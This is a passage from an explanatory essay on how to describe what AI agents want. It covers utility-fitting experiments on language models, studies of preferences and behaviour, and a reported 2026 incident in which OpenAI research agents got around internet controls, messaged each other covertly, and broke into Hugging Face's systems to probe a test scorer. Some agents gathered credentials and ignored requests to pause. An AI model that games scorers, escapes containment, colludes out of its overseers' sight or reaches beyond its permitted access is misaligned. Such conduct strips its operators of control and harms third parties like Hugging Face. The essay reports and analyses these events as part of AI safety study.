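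The agent could switch abruptly without any change in what it values. Suppose the good lever pays 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and the agent is 95% sure that it has the good one (odds of 19 to 1). Each failure to pay divides the odds by four, to 4.75, then 1.19, then 0.30. An agent that only wants payments should therefore switch after the third failure in a row. A surer agent would take longer, and a switch after five failures would fit one that began about 99.7% sure.

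The example also limits Turner's argument, because this network does receive past rewards as inputs and its choices depend on them. However, it does not show that the network values reward for its own sake. Turner's definition of a reward optimiser depends on whether an agent would choose reward without the task or the task without reward, and this network cannot face that choice because its task is to collect the reward.

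The mouse's junction would allow a more exact test of information-gathering. With the values used earlier, the detour is worthwhile only if the smell is right more than about 56% of the time. An experimenter could train a network on mazes where the smell's reliability varies and is indicated at the start, then test it at reliability levels not used in training. A network that weighs the value of information should change its route near 56%, while one that had only learned to visit junctions would go there at every level. The flooded mine offers a similar test of hedging, in which an agent that judges outcomes by the number of survivors should change its choice at 90% certainty.

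### What carries over to larger systems

The CoinRun agents show that an agent can learn an unintended goal despite a correct reward and plenty of varied practice, and the Sokoban networks show that training without a model of the environment can still produce planning. These experiments on small agents do not show how common either result is in other systems. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second type of network and preliminary signs in a second game, but they say it is still unknown whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan.

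The methods are also hard to transfer to language models. The maze and Sokoban networks process images in grids that line up with the board, so a researcher can see which number belongs to which square. A language model has no such map of the situations it deals with. It also learns from a great deal of text before reward training begins, so it may already represent ideas such as "reward" and "test" by then. Turner's essay acknowledges that it does not analyse how this changes the starting point.

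Larger models train on more varied situations, which should separate many goals that are indistinguishable in a small game. But variety helps only if it separates the intended goal from the one the agent might learn instead. Langosco and colleagues could fix most of the CoinRun problem by moving the coin in 2% of levels because they already knew that the agent might confuse the coin with the end of the level. A developer of a general-purpose assistant would first have to think of the possible confusion, then find situations in which the two goals lead to different behaviour.

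## Experiments on language models' preferences

Researchers can ask a language model what it prefers, which they cannot do with a maze-running network. Developers first train a language model to continue text, then train it further to respond helpfully to users. Its answers about what it prefers are called stated preferences, and researchers can collect them for almost any outcome that can be described in a sentence. They have tested whether these answers fit a utility function and whether that function predicts what the model does in other tasks.

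### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected 500 written outcomes, including "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They showed 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models two outcomes at a time, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and told them to answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also asked it with the options swapped. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used a program to choose which pairs to ask about, favouring those whose estimated utilities were close and whose outcomes had seldom appeared.

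A model's answer can vary from one try to the next, so the researchers gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), as if every new question drew the utility afresh from a bell curve. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. Suppose a horse has an average utility of 1.2 and a spread of 0.8, and a kayak has 0.5 and 0.6. The averages differ by 0.7 and the square root is 1, so the model should choose the horse with probability Φ(0.7), about 76%. Doubling both spreads would lower this to 64%. If other comparisons give a New York apartment an average of 2.5 and a spread of 0.6, the formula predicts that the model will choose the apartment over the kayak 99% of the time, even if nobody has asked about that pair.

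Larger models more often chose the same outcome regardless of the order of the options, which Mazeika and colleagues treat as a sign of completeness. To check transitivity, they sampled triples of outcomes and looked for cycles. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted withheld choices more accurately for larger models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, using outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. Their fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of withheld choices on average.

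This is good evidence for the fit claim and, for forced choices, also supports the prediction claim. It is much more informative than the twitching creature's utility function, because a thousand fitted numbers cover more than a hundred thousand pairs. Prediction was less accurate when Mazeika and colleagues let models answer freely, for example by asking which painting in a museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time, which is far better than chance when there are many paintings but leaves many answers unexplained.

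### Gambles, delays and internal activity

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives utilities from preferences between gambles. These experiments derive them from how often a model chooses one outcome over another, so nothing guarantees that they will predict its attitude to gambles. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by adding gambles to the list of outcomes, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. If a model follows expected utility, an even chance of the horse or the kayak should have a utility of 0.85. The average difference between a gamble's fitted utility and its expected utility was smaller in larger models. The same was true for uncertain events with no stated probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election came close to the average over the possible candidates. Larger models were therefore closer to expected utility on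 average, but there could still be systematic exceptions like the Allais paradox.

Choices between immediate and delayed money fit a fixed utility function less well. Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, $1,000 immediately or some other sum after a delay of up to 60 months. A hyperbolic curve, in which a delay of n months divides the value of money by 1 + kn, fitted its choices much better than a constant discount factor. If k were 0.1, the model would prefer $1,000 now to $1,050 in a month, which would be worth $955 to it. But it would prefer $1,050 in 13 months, worth $457, to $1,000 in 12 months, worth $455. After a year, its preference between these last two sums would reverse even if it had learned nothing new. The researchers did not observe such a reversal directly, because they always made one of the sums available immediately.

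For the mechanism claim, they trained linear probes on a model's internal activity while it read a single outcome. The probes predicted the average and spread of the outcome's utility, and in larger models they accounted for the model's choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. These probes only read the activity, whereas Bush and colleagues also edited the plans stored in their Sokoban network.

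Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model to answer as a simulated assembly of American citizens would, which raised its agreement with the assembly on new questions from 73.2% to 90.6%. This shows that developers can change a model's stated preferences, but retraining can change those answers even if the model has no separate store of utilities.

### Ten lives for one

The study's most striking result concerns human lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of lives in different countries and fitted a curve for each country,

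U(N) = a ln N + b.

"Utility Engineering" concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If the utility of N lives is a ln(N) + b, with the same slope a for both countries, the exchange rate is exp[(b_Japan − b_US)/a]. With a slope of 0.5, a gap of 1.15 between b_Japan and b_US gives a rate of about ten to one, while a gap of 0.8 gives about five to one. A modest difference in utility can therefore produce a large exchange rate, especially if the model's choices depend only weakly on the number of lives.

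Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the ranking of countries came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o about every pair of the 11 countries on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, and it chose the middle every time. When they removed the midpoint, it again rated some countries above others. They conclude that such answers depend largely on how the question is asked and do not reveal stable inner preferences. They acknowledge that they averaged ratings and did not recalculate the exchange rates.

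Their experiment shows that a forced choice can turn a neutral answer into a ranking, but it doesn't show that the ranking is noise, since random answers would have averaged out. The model may break ties in a consistent way, which could explain choosing one Japanese life over one American life, but not choosing one Japanese life over five American lives. The model may also have learned in training to give the neutral answer, as Mazeika and colleagues suggest when they note that a model may deny such preferences if asked outright.

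An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by keeping the neutral option and offering unequal numbers of lives. Given a choice between saving five American lives and one Japanese life, a model that values lives equally should save the five Americans, and a model with the reported exchange rate should save the Japanese person. A model with a general reluctance to compare lives would choose the neutral option.

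### Order and wording

A model's answer to a forced choice can also depend on the order of the options. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders, so always answering "A" counts as choosing each option half the time. They argue that this pattern expresses indifference, and show that averaging makes the fitted utilities better at predicting choices left out of the fitting. GPT-4o also chose the money in both orders when they raised it to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered the money to $1,000.

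The example doesn't distinguish indifference from incomplete preferences. Thornley's test requires a small improvement. If GPT-4o were indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should choose $3,100 over the car in both orders. If it still answered "A" both times, its preferences would look incomplete, like those of the person torn between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. The example jumps to $10,000, skipping the amounts that could separate the two possibilities. Averaging over the two orders also makes the fitted utilities less useful for prediction, because they can't predict that GPT-4o will choose the car over $3,000 when a user lists the car first.

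Khan and colleagues found that small changes in wording could substantially change models' answers. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, and either reversed the order of the answer scale or asked for a number in place of the full answer. The models' answers often shifted by more than people's answers typically differ between countries. In another experiment, models compared cover letters written in different cultural styles, and asking for reasons before the rating substantially changed several of their preferences.

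Mazeika and colleagues' robustness checks partly address this objection. They translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the questions, relabelled the options, and placed the questions after long software engineering logs. For both GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the utilities remained highly correlated across these variations.

Both sets of findings can be true. The outcomes range from a kayak to an asteroid strike, so the overall correlation can stay high even if the model's choices change between outcomes with similar utilities. None of these checks offered a neutral option, so they address the objection about wording but not the one about forced choice. Telling a model to answer as a particular politician had a much larger effect. The correlation between its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Donald Trump was only 0.13.

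Researchers can also ask a model to express its preferences as prices. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one utility function can account for both a model's dollar valuations and its pairwise choices, and concludes that the two sets of judgments are inconsistent with each other.

### Making an outcome better

If a utility function describes a model that prefers A to B, the model should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by rewriting 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes in seven versions each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each, and checked whether the model's rate of choosing the outcome ever fell as the outcome improved.

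On average, only 59.5% of the sequences never fell. When the models compared two versions directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. The failures appeared when they compared those versions with something else.

This test is very strict. Win rates of 35%, 50%, 48% and 75% fail because of one small dip. Mazeika and colleagues' formula allows such dips even when the average utility rises. For example, if the fourth version leads its rival by 1.0 with a combined spread of 1, its win rate is 84%, but if the fifth version leads by 1.2 with a combined spread of 1.5, its win rate is only 79%. The test is lenient in one respect, because a model whose choices never change passes. The top scorer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on, reached 80.1% partly because its win rates stayed fairly flat as the outcomes improved.

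Ajayi and colleagues therefore ran a second test, to see whether an outcome's position in the sequence of versions helped to predict withheld choices. On a scale where guessing scores 50%, the predictions scored 91.8%, compared with 66.4% after the researchers shuffled the positions. A utility function thus predicts the general direction of a model's choices well, but is less reliable for small differences.

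The results do not support Mazeika and colleagues' claim that preferences become more coherent as models grow. With reasoning turned on, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini kept the order in 74.3% of sequences, while the larger GPT-5.4 did so in 58.6%. Letting the GPT-5.4 models reason before answering raised their scores by 17 to 33 percentage points. Scores also varied by subject, with models averaging 68% without reasoning on outcomes about life and species but 38% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing disagreements in the text they learned from.

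### From stated preferences to behaviour

Consistent answers would matter much more if they predicted how a model behaves on other tasks. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested this in five unnamed frontier models in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* The institute's August 2026 summary reports that the models' preferences clearly affected their advice and refusals but had little or no effect on how well they performed.

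The researchers first measured preferences among 72 potential donation recipients. They derived one ranking from pairwise choices and another by asking each model to rank 36 of the recipients directly. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order. As a control, they asked the models to rank the recipients alphabetically, which the models did almost perfectly. This shows that the models could follow ranking instructions and that their preference rankings were not alphabetical. Consistency alone is weak evidence about values, because an alphabetical ranking also contains no cycles and can be represented by a utility function.

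When a simulated user asked which of two recipients to support, the models' advice closely matched their stated preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. All five models also refused to give advice more often when the question involved recipients they ranked low. Three models gave different reasons for refusing depending on the recipients. They said the choice was personal in 96% to 99% of refusals involving the most preferred recipients, compared with 51% to 61% for the least preferred.

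Slama and colleagues then gave the models yes-or-no questions about short passages from the BoolQ test and told them that correct answers would win money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred. In one of them, accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.5%, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. One model showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship. On longer tasks that required tools, including cybersecurity challenges, they found no effect in any model. They tested only ten recipients per model on these tasks and caution that they could have missed a small effect.

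Models' preferences were most strongly linked to their behavior when the task most resembled the original measurement. Asking "Which should I donate to?" is similar to asking "Which do you prefer?", and the donation prompt described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged models to express their own views. Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak effects on performance. Training models to be helpful may outweigh their preferences, or the preferences may be learned associations that do not motivate behavior. They also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so their results provide little evidence about whether models deliberately pursue goals.

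Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models' preferences affect the quality of their work. They asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won a competition. Each comparison kept the task the same and changed only whether that outcome ranked high or low in the model's fitted utilities. Three other models then judged the entries without knowing which outcome each entry was meant to support.

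| Difference between the two prompts | Share of comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome or low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Encouragement to make an effort or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" in the description of the writer's role | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is statistically indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Encouragement had a reliable effect in 25 of the 28, so the models could do better work and the judges could recognise it. An agent that wanted the high-utility outcomes and believed the offer should have done better work to get them. The models may not have believed that a sponsor existed, although the harmful outcomes lowered quality under a similar arrangement. The researchers chose those outcomes because developers had probably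 trained models to avoid them, so the lower quality may reflect that training more than any general weighing of consequences.

*Value Leakage* (2026) gives some evidence on the other side, reporting that models' persistence in a task leading to a donation depended on who would receive the money. Persistence measures how long a model keeps going, while Slama and colleagues measured whether it succeeded, so preferences could affect persistence without visibly affecting success. Fitted utilities therefore predict more than answers to forced choices, but researchers have to establish separately which kinds of behaviour they predict.

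### Risk and unknown odds

Expected utility theory also predicts how an agent will hedge, given its beliefs and preferences. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), researchers asked models to estimate their own chances of success, then tested whether the models' decisions maximised some increasing function of profit given those estimates. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues collect a model's probabilities and decisions, then find the costs that would best explain the decisions. Many combinations of goals and beliefs can explain the same behaviour. Measuring beliefs separately reduces this problem if the probabilities a model reports are the ones that affect its choices.

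In the 2025 experiments, all the models were averse to risk. For most of them, this aversion was roughly constant except after larger losses, when it fell. Constant aversion corresponds to an exponential utility function, and a bend in that function in the region of losses could account for the drop. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models differ stably in their attitudes to risk and that most become more cautious under pressure.

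*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a choice between a bet with a known 50% chance of winning and a bet on an urn with two colours in unknown proportions. Most models chose the known odds almost every time, much more consistently than people do. This fits the worst-case rule, but it also fits expected utility, because a model that thinks both colours equally likely is indifferent between the bets and can always break the tie in favour of the known odds. An experimenter could rule out tie-breaking by making the urn's prize slightly larger and letting the model bet on either colour. An expected-utility maximiser would then prefer at least one urn bet to the known odds, because at least one colour must have a probability of 50% or more. Steering two small models toward sadness weakened their preference for known odds, although sadness provides no information about the urn.

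### Paying for information

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) provides the clearest test of whether models pay sensibly for information. Seven models could pay for a test before deciding how to proceed with an unreliable source of information. Testing was the best first step in 42 of the 74 scenarios and a waste of money in the other 32. In one scenario, the test cost 0.30 but would have saved only about 0.05 in expected later costs, raising the total expected cost from 10.01 to 10.26.

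The seven models each faced 32 scenarios where testing was wasteful, and they paid for the test in 108 of the 224 decisions. In 61 of those cases, the test had no expected benefit even before the fee. An agent that values information only as a means would never pay for such a test if it calculated correctly. An agent that also valued information for its own sake, like Cooper and Velasquez's agent with a bonus for learning, might pay. But the models also skipped tests that were worth the fee, and a fixed bonus for information would make that mistake less likely. Calculation errors, or a habit of testing with little regard for the fee, are at least as plausible as explanations.

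Developers can add the missing calculation themselves. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave agents an explicit rule for deciding when to ask the user a question. The rule compares the expected gain in utility from an answer with the burden of interrupting the user. In four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, it matched or outperformed the best hand-tuned confidence thresholds. An agent built this way computes with a utility function when it decides whether to ask, and anyone can check this in the code. The results don't show whether the language model inside the agent would do the same calculation unaided.

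### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An agent that keeps making the same mistake may be pursuing the wrong goal, while one that makes a different mistake each time is harder to describe by any goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these patterns by running a model at least 30 times on each question. They divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

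Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance measures how much individual results differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model fails in the same way every time, and close to 1 if its failures are almost entirely inconsistent.

For coding tasks, a program either passes or fails each of a set of automatic checks. If a model's programs pass a check with probability p, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p). The averages over all checks for three possible models are:

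| Results over many runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes half the checks, never passes the rest | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes every check half the time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Passes every check 90% of the time | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The model in the last row fails least often, but its failures are the most inconsistent.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. The fact that harder questions take longer does not fully explain this, because on the same question, runs of above-average length were less consistent than shorter ones, with similar accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on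 easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy.

In a simpler experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, meaning that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. The researchers infer that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

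The measurements support that forecast only indirectly, because bias and variance describe results rather than goals. Levine's delivery drone would fly to the same highway every time because its map is wrong. Its error would be pure bias, even though its goal is correct. A good rock paper scissors player deliberately varies each move while pursuing a single goal. An agent that misbehaves only when it notices a particular detail would also seem inconsistent if that detail varied between runs and the researchers did not record it.

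Averaging several attempts reduces variance without affecting bias. For the model that passes every check 90% of the time, averaging the results of nine independent attempts would reduce the variance from 0.09 to 0.01 and the error-incoherence from 0.9 to 0.5. This works for answers to questions, but not for actions an agent has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks with a definite correct answer, where they believed training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They expect a different result if developers reward the wrong thing. A more capable model would then come closer to its training objective and vary less between runs, so its remaining error would come mostly from the difference between that objective and what the developers wanted.

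## Observations of language models in use

People usually ask language models for help with things like a letter or a quarrel, and rarely ask them to choose between unrelated things. An observer therefore has to infer what a model values from the help it gives. Records of such use show how models behave when no researcher has set up the choice, but without that control they seldom show what a model would have done if one detail had been different.

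### Values in ordinary conversations

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used language models to identify the values in Claude's replies across 700,000 anonymised conversations from its Claude.ai service. A value, such as "human wellbeing" or "factual accuracy", was any consideration about what is good or right that seemed to influence a reply to a subjective question. This definition concerns only the text of the replies. The analysis identified 3,307 values, and VentureBeat's *Anthropic just analyzed 700,000 Claude conversations* reported that the values Claude expressed changed with the context, for example between relationship advice and historical analysis.

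A list that long is hard to compare across models. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* reduced it to four axes. The researchers first merged the values by hand into 339 broader ones. They then sampled 309,815 conversations about subjective tasks, divided evenly across three models and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, or about 5,000 for each combination of model and language. Claude marked which of the 339 values were present in each conversation and recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

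Each conversation thus became a row of 339 ones and zeros, and the researchers looked for values that tend to occur together. Warm replies, for example, are often also encouraging and less often rigorous. A typical technique of this kind gives each value a positive or negative weight, and a conversation's position on an axis is the sum of the weights of the values it contains. After controlling for the task, the topic and the user's own values, the researchers compared average positions:

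| Axis | Typical value at each end | Models leaning each way | Languages leaning furthest each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | accommodation; harm reduction | Sonnet 4.6; Opus 4.7 | Arabic; English |
| Warmth or rigor | encouragement; accuracy | Sonnet 4.6; Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | Hindi and Arabic; English and Russian |
| Depth or brevity | nuance; compliance | Opus 4.7; Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | English; Arabic |
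| Candor or execution | intellectual honesty; results orientation | Opus 4.7; Opus 4.6 | Dutch; Indonesian |

The four axes capture 15% of the variation in values that remains after allowing for other factors, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. If all 339 values varied equally and independently, four axes would capture only about 1.2%, so the pattern is real. But the axes leave most of the variation unexplained, and they are poor predictors of which values will appear in any particular reply.

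The differences between models are also small compared with the differences between conversations. On the first axis, Opus 4.7 averages 0.24 standard deviations toward caution and Sonnet 4.6 averages 0.14 toward deference. If positions follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation will be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time. The averages do match users' earlier comments that Opus 4.7 hedges its answers more than other models.

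### Changing values or changing facts

Three models with different weights can have three different sets of preferences. The variation between languages is harder to interpret, because the same model leans toward warmth in Hindi and toward rigor in Russian. In Anthropic's example, two people who ask about the same business plan in those two languages come away with different impressions of its quality. Anthropic does not know the cause. Training may have instilled the intended values less thoroughly in languages with less data, or the text in some languages may come from different kinds of writing. Claude may also be responding to different conversational norms.

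Only the last explanation would fit one fixed ranking applied to different facts. Suppose Claude's only goal is for the user to fix a flaw in the plan. It believes, rightly or wrongly, that gentle criticism has a 60% chance of working on either reader, while blunt criticism has a 70% chance with the Russian speaker and a 40% chance with the Hindi speaker. Claude should then be blunt in Russian and gentle in Hindi, just as the rescuers at the mine choose differently when their information changes.

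An experimenter could test this by having the Hindi speaker add that only blunt criticism has ever made them change a plan. If Claude's utility function is fixed and it believes the user, it should now be as blunt as it is in Russian. If it stays gentler, the language is affecting its replies in some other way. The experimenter could also ask Claude for its probabilities in both languages. If these were the same and the replies still differed, its reported beliefs would not explain the difference.

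A further test could distinguish a change in values from a habit of tone by making the flaw increasingly harmful to the user. A model that gives warmth extra weight in Hindi should still give up that warmth once the harm is great enough, whereas a habit would persist. In all these tests, the experimenter has to specify beforehand which facts may affect the choice. Otherwise "the user wrote in Hindi" can always count as a relevant fact, and a fixed ranking will fit any behaviour.

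The conversations don't allow these comparisons because they include no control group. People choose their own language and model and bring their own problems. Anthropic's controls remove some of these differences, but users' ages or professions may also affect the replies. Researchers could avoid much of this problem by translating one set of requests into all 20 languages and sending every version to every model. They would also need to check the labelling, since Claude may recognise warmth more readily in some languages.

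Anthropic was also studying its own product. In February 2026 it began a pilot in which outside groups, including the AI evaluation organisation METR, could ask their own questions about samples of conversations. This lets them look for things the company might overlook, though Claude still reads the conversations and answers the questions.

### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 led to a public argument about what a group of AI agents had been trying to do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. During internal tests of hacking ability, its models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No one had directed them to do this. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research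 model running as many separate agents, each with its own task. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but they found a way to exchange messages and began dividing up the work.

OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, access to records of the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents joined the exchange of messages and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many agents had tasks that were probably impossible. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

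*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) reports that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the automatic scorer. The agents already had a way to produce the answer to any task, but they believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the permitted method. Cotra had initially assumed that they were trying to steal the answers, but found that this was wrong.

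OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check the agents expected, so their effort did not improve their scores. An observer who knew only the results might conclude that the agents had no interest in their scores. Their behavior makes more sense once the observer knows what they believed, as with Levine's delivery drone and its faulty map.

### Score, task or power

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model look for reasons in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

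| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Wider access to infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts are rough. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications in detail, and they found that the model doing the analysis, which was one of the models involved in the incident, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

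OpenAI describes much of the behaviour as reward hacking, which means completing tasks in unintended ways to get a higher reward. This explains why agents that already had the answer kept working for days. A reader of Cotra's post proposed a simpler description, that the system was trying very hard to complete the task. But the instructions allowed only one method and warned that any other would fail, so an agent trying to complete the task as set had no reason to disguise a forbidden method. If "completing the task" instead means getting it marked as complete, the two descriptions lead to the same predictions.

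Turner's argument about reward suggests another possibility, that the model learned a habit of looking for loopholes whenever it got stuck. This would fit OpenAI's finding that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training reinforced them. Such a habit could prompt the model to start looking for a loophole, but it does not easily explain the long, detailed plans to mislead one particular scorer.

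The interest of 66 agents in wider access is ambiguous evidence that AI systems seek power because it is useful for almost any goal. Tarsney's results gave reason to doubt how much that idea predicts, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that its leading defences are too weak to support the conclusion that AI will disempower humanity. In this incident, access was often a means to something specific. One agent that had coordinated much of the earlier work seems to have lost interest in the attack once others found nothing in Hugging Face's systems that would help with its plan. But OpenAI also reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and gathered access and information for the group.

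Cotra considers the incident more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to an AI takeover, and expects agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company within another six months. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objects that even score-seeking is an inferred motive, and that the incident does not show that agents would go on to seek power persistently and take over. The commenter is right about the evidence, but Cotra also bases the forecast on how quickly the agents' abilities are growing.

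Some of the public disagreement was about the word "want". Haggstrom's *Going rogue* quotes the cybersecurity professor Oli Buckley, who denied that "the AI wanted to hack something". Cheung's *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means* quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who uses "want" for outward behaviour that can reasonably be seen as fulfilling aims, whether or not the system feels anything. Both can be right if the agents broke in only to learn about the scorer. In that case they did not want to hack for its own sake, but they still intended the break-in, in Ashton's legal sense, as a means.

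The test devised by Ward and colleagues could separate the three descriptions. An experimenter would convince an agent that it would get full marks whatever it did. An agent that wanted only the score should then stop trying to influence the scorer, while one that wanted to complete the task should keep looking for a permitted solution. An agent that wanted power for its own sake should keep collecting access. But Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model and could only study what it had already done. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't run it either.

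### Making sense of the behaviour as a whole

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman offer a way to choose between such descriptions. On their account, the right description of what a chatbot wants is the one that best makes sense of its behaviour as a whole. This is a form of interpretationism, the view that to have beliefs and desires is to be interpretable in terms of them. Dennett holds a well-known version. On this view, a desire need not correspond to any particular part of the network, and the chatbot need not be conscious to have one.

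*AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes two versions of interpretationism. Pure interpretationism counts a system as having a belief whenever someone can interpret it that way, so even a thermometer might have beliefs. Supplemented interpretationism adds conditions, such as Dennett's requirement that the interpretation explain the system better than its physics or design does. Physics and a wiring diagram explain a thermometer perfectly well, but nobody could use them to explain why hundreds of agents spent days investigating a scorer. We can explain that behavior by saying that the agents wanted to pass and thought the scorer would check their method.

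The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider a model's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that even research on internal states has to start from behaviour across many contexts to identify those states as beliefs, desires or intentions.

The simplest explanation of Claude's behavior might be that it wants to give each user a helpful reply but has different beliefs about what speakers of different languages find helpful. This could explain both the warmth in Hindi and the rigor in Russian. It would be much less convincing if Claude stayed warm after a Hindi speaker had asked for bluntness, because it would have to explain that conversation too.

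In the Hugging Face case, a desire for a high score fits most of the agents' recorded reasoning but not all of their behaviour. Cotra reports that some agents volunteered for experiments that risked their own tasks so that others could learn from the results. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This explains why the agent had little to lose, but not why it cared about helping the others. OpenAI suggests that the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents worked together, and a general tendency to cooperate could also explain the sacrifices.

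An interpreter could instead say that the group wanted to defeat the scorer and used its members' efforts to do so. That makes sense of the sacrifices and the division of labour. It fits less well with the agents that disrupted each other's work and ignored requests to pause. A few agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

An account of the models' goals also has to fit their behaviour in other settings. In a later test, OpenAI found that using the instructions and software from its public ChatGPT service could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Saying that a model wants a high score does not by itself explain this difference. An interpreter has to add either that the model also wants to follow its operator's rules, and gives them more weight when the instructions spell them out, or that different instructions give it different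 wants. The agents in the incident also knew that they were taking a test, and models that suspect a test may behave differently from models in ordinary use.

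## Descriptions by plans, commitments and structured goals

Goal sets, utility functions and desires all explain a choice by what an agent wants and believes when it chooses. People also act on earlier decisions. Someone who decided last week to fly home on Sunday doesn't usually reconsider on Sunday morning, and has probably turned down invitations that conflict with the flight. The philosopher Michael Bratman based a theory of intention on this kind of commitment, and computer scientists have used the theory to design software agents.

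### Partial plans

Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which fix some things and leave others open. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, give the example of a person who decides to buy a book on the way back from a lecture, without yet choosing a route or a credit card. The decision settles whether to buy the book, so the person can stop considering it. It also raises the questions of how to get to the shop and how to pay, which they must answer in time to carry out the plan. The plan rules out options that conflict with it, so if it includes paying in cash, they can't spend all their cash at lunch, but they can if the method of payment is still open.

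The world may change while an agent is thinking. A plan reduces how much the agent has to think about, but only if the agent doesn't keep reconsidering it.

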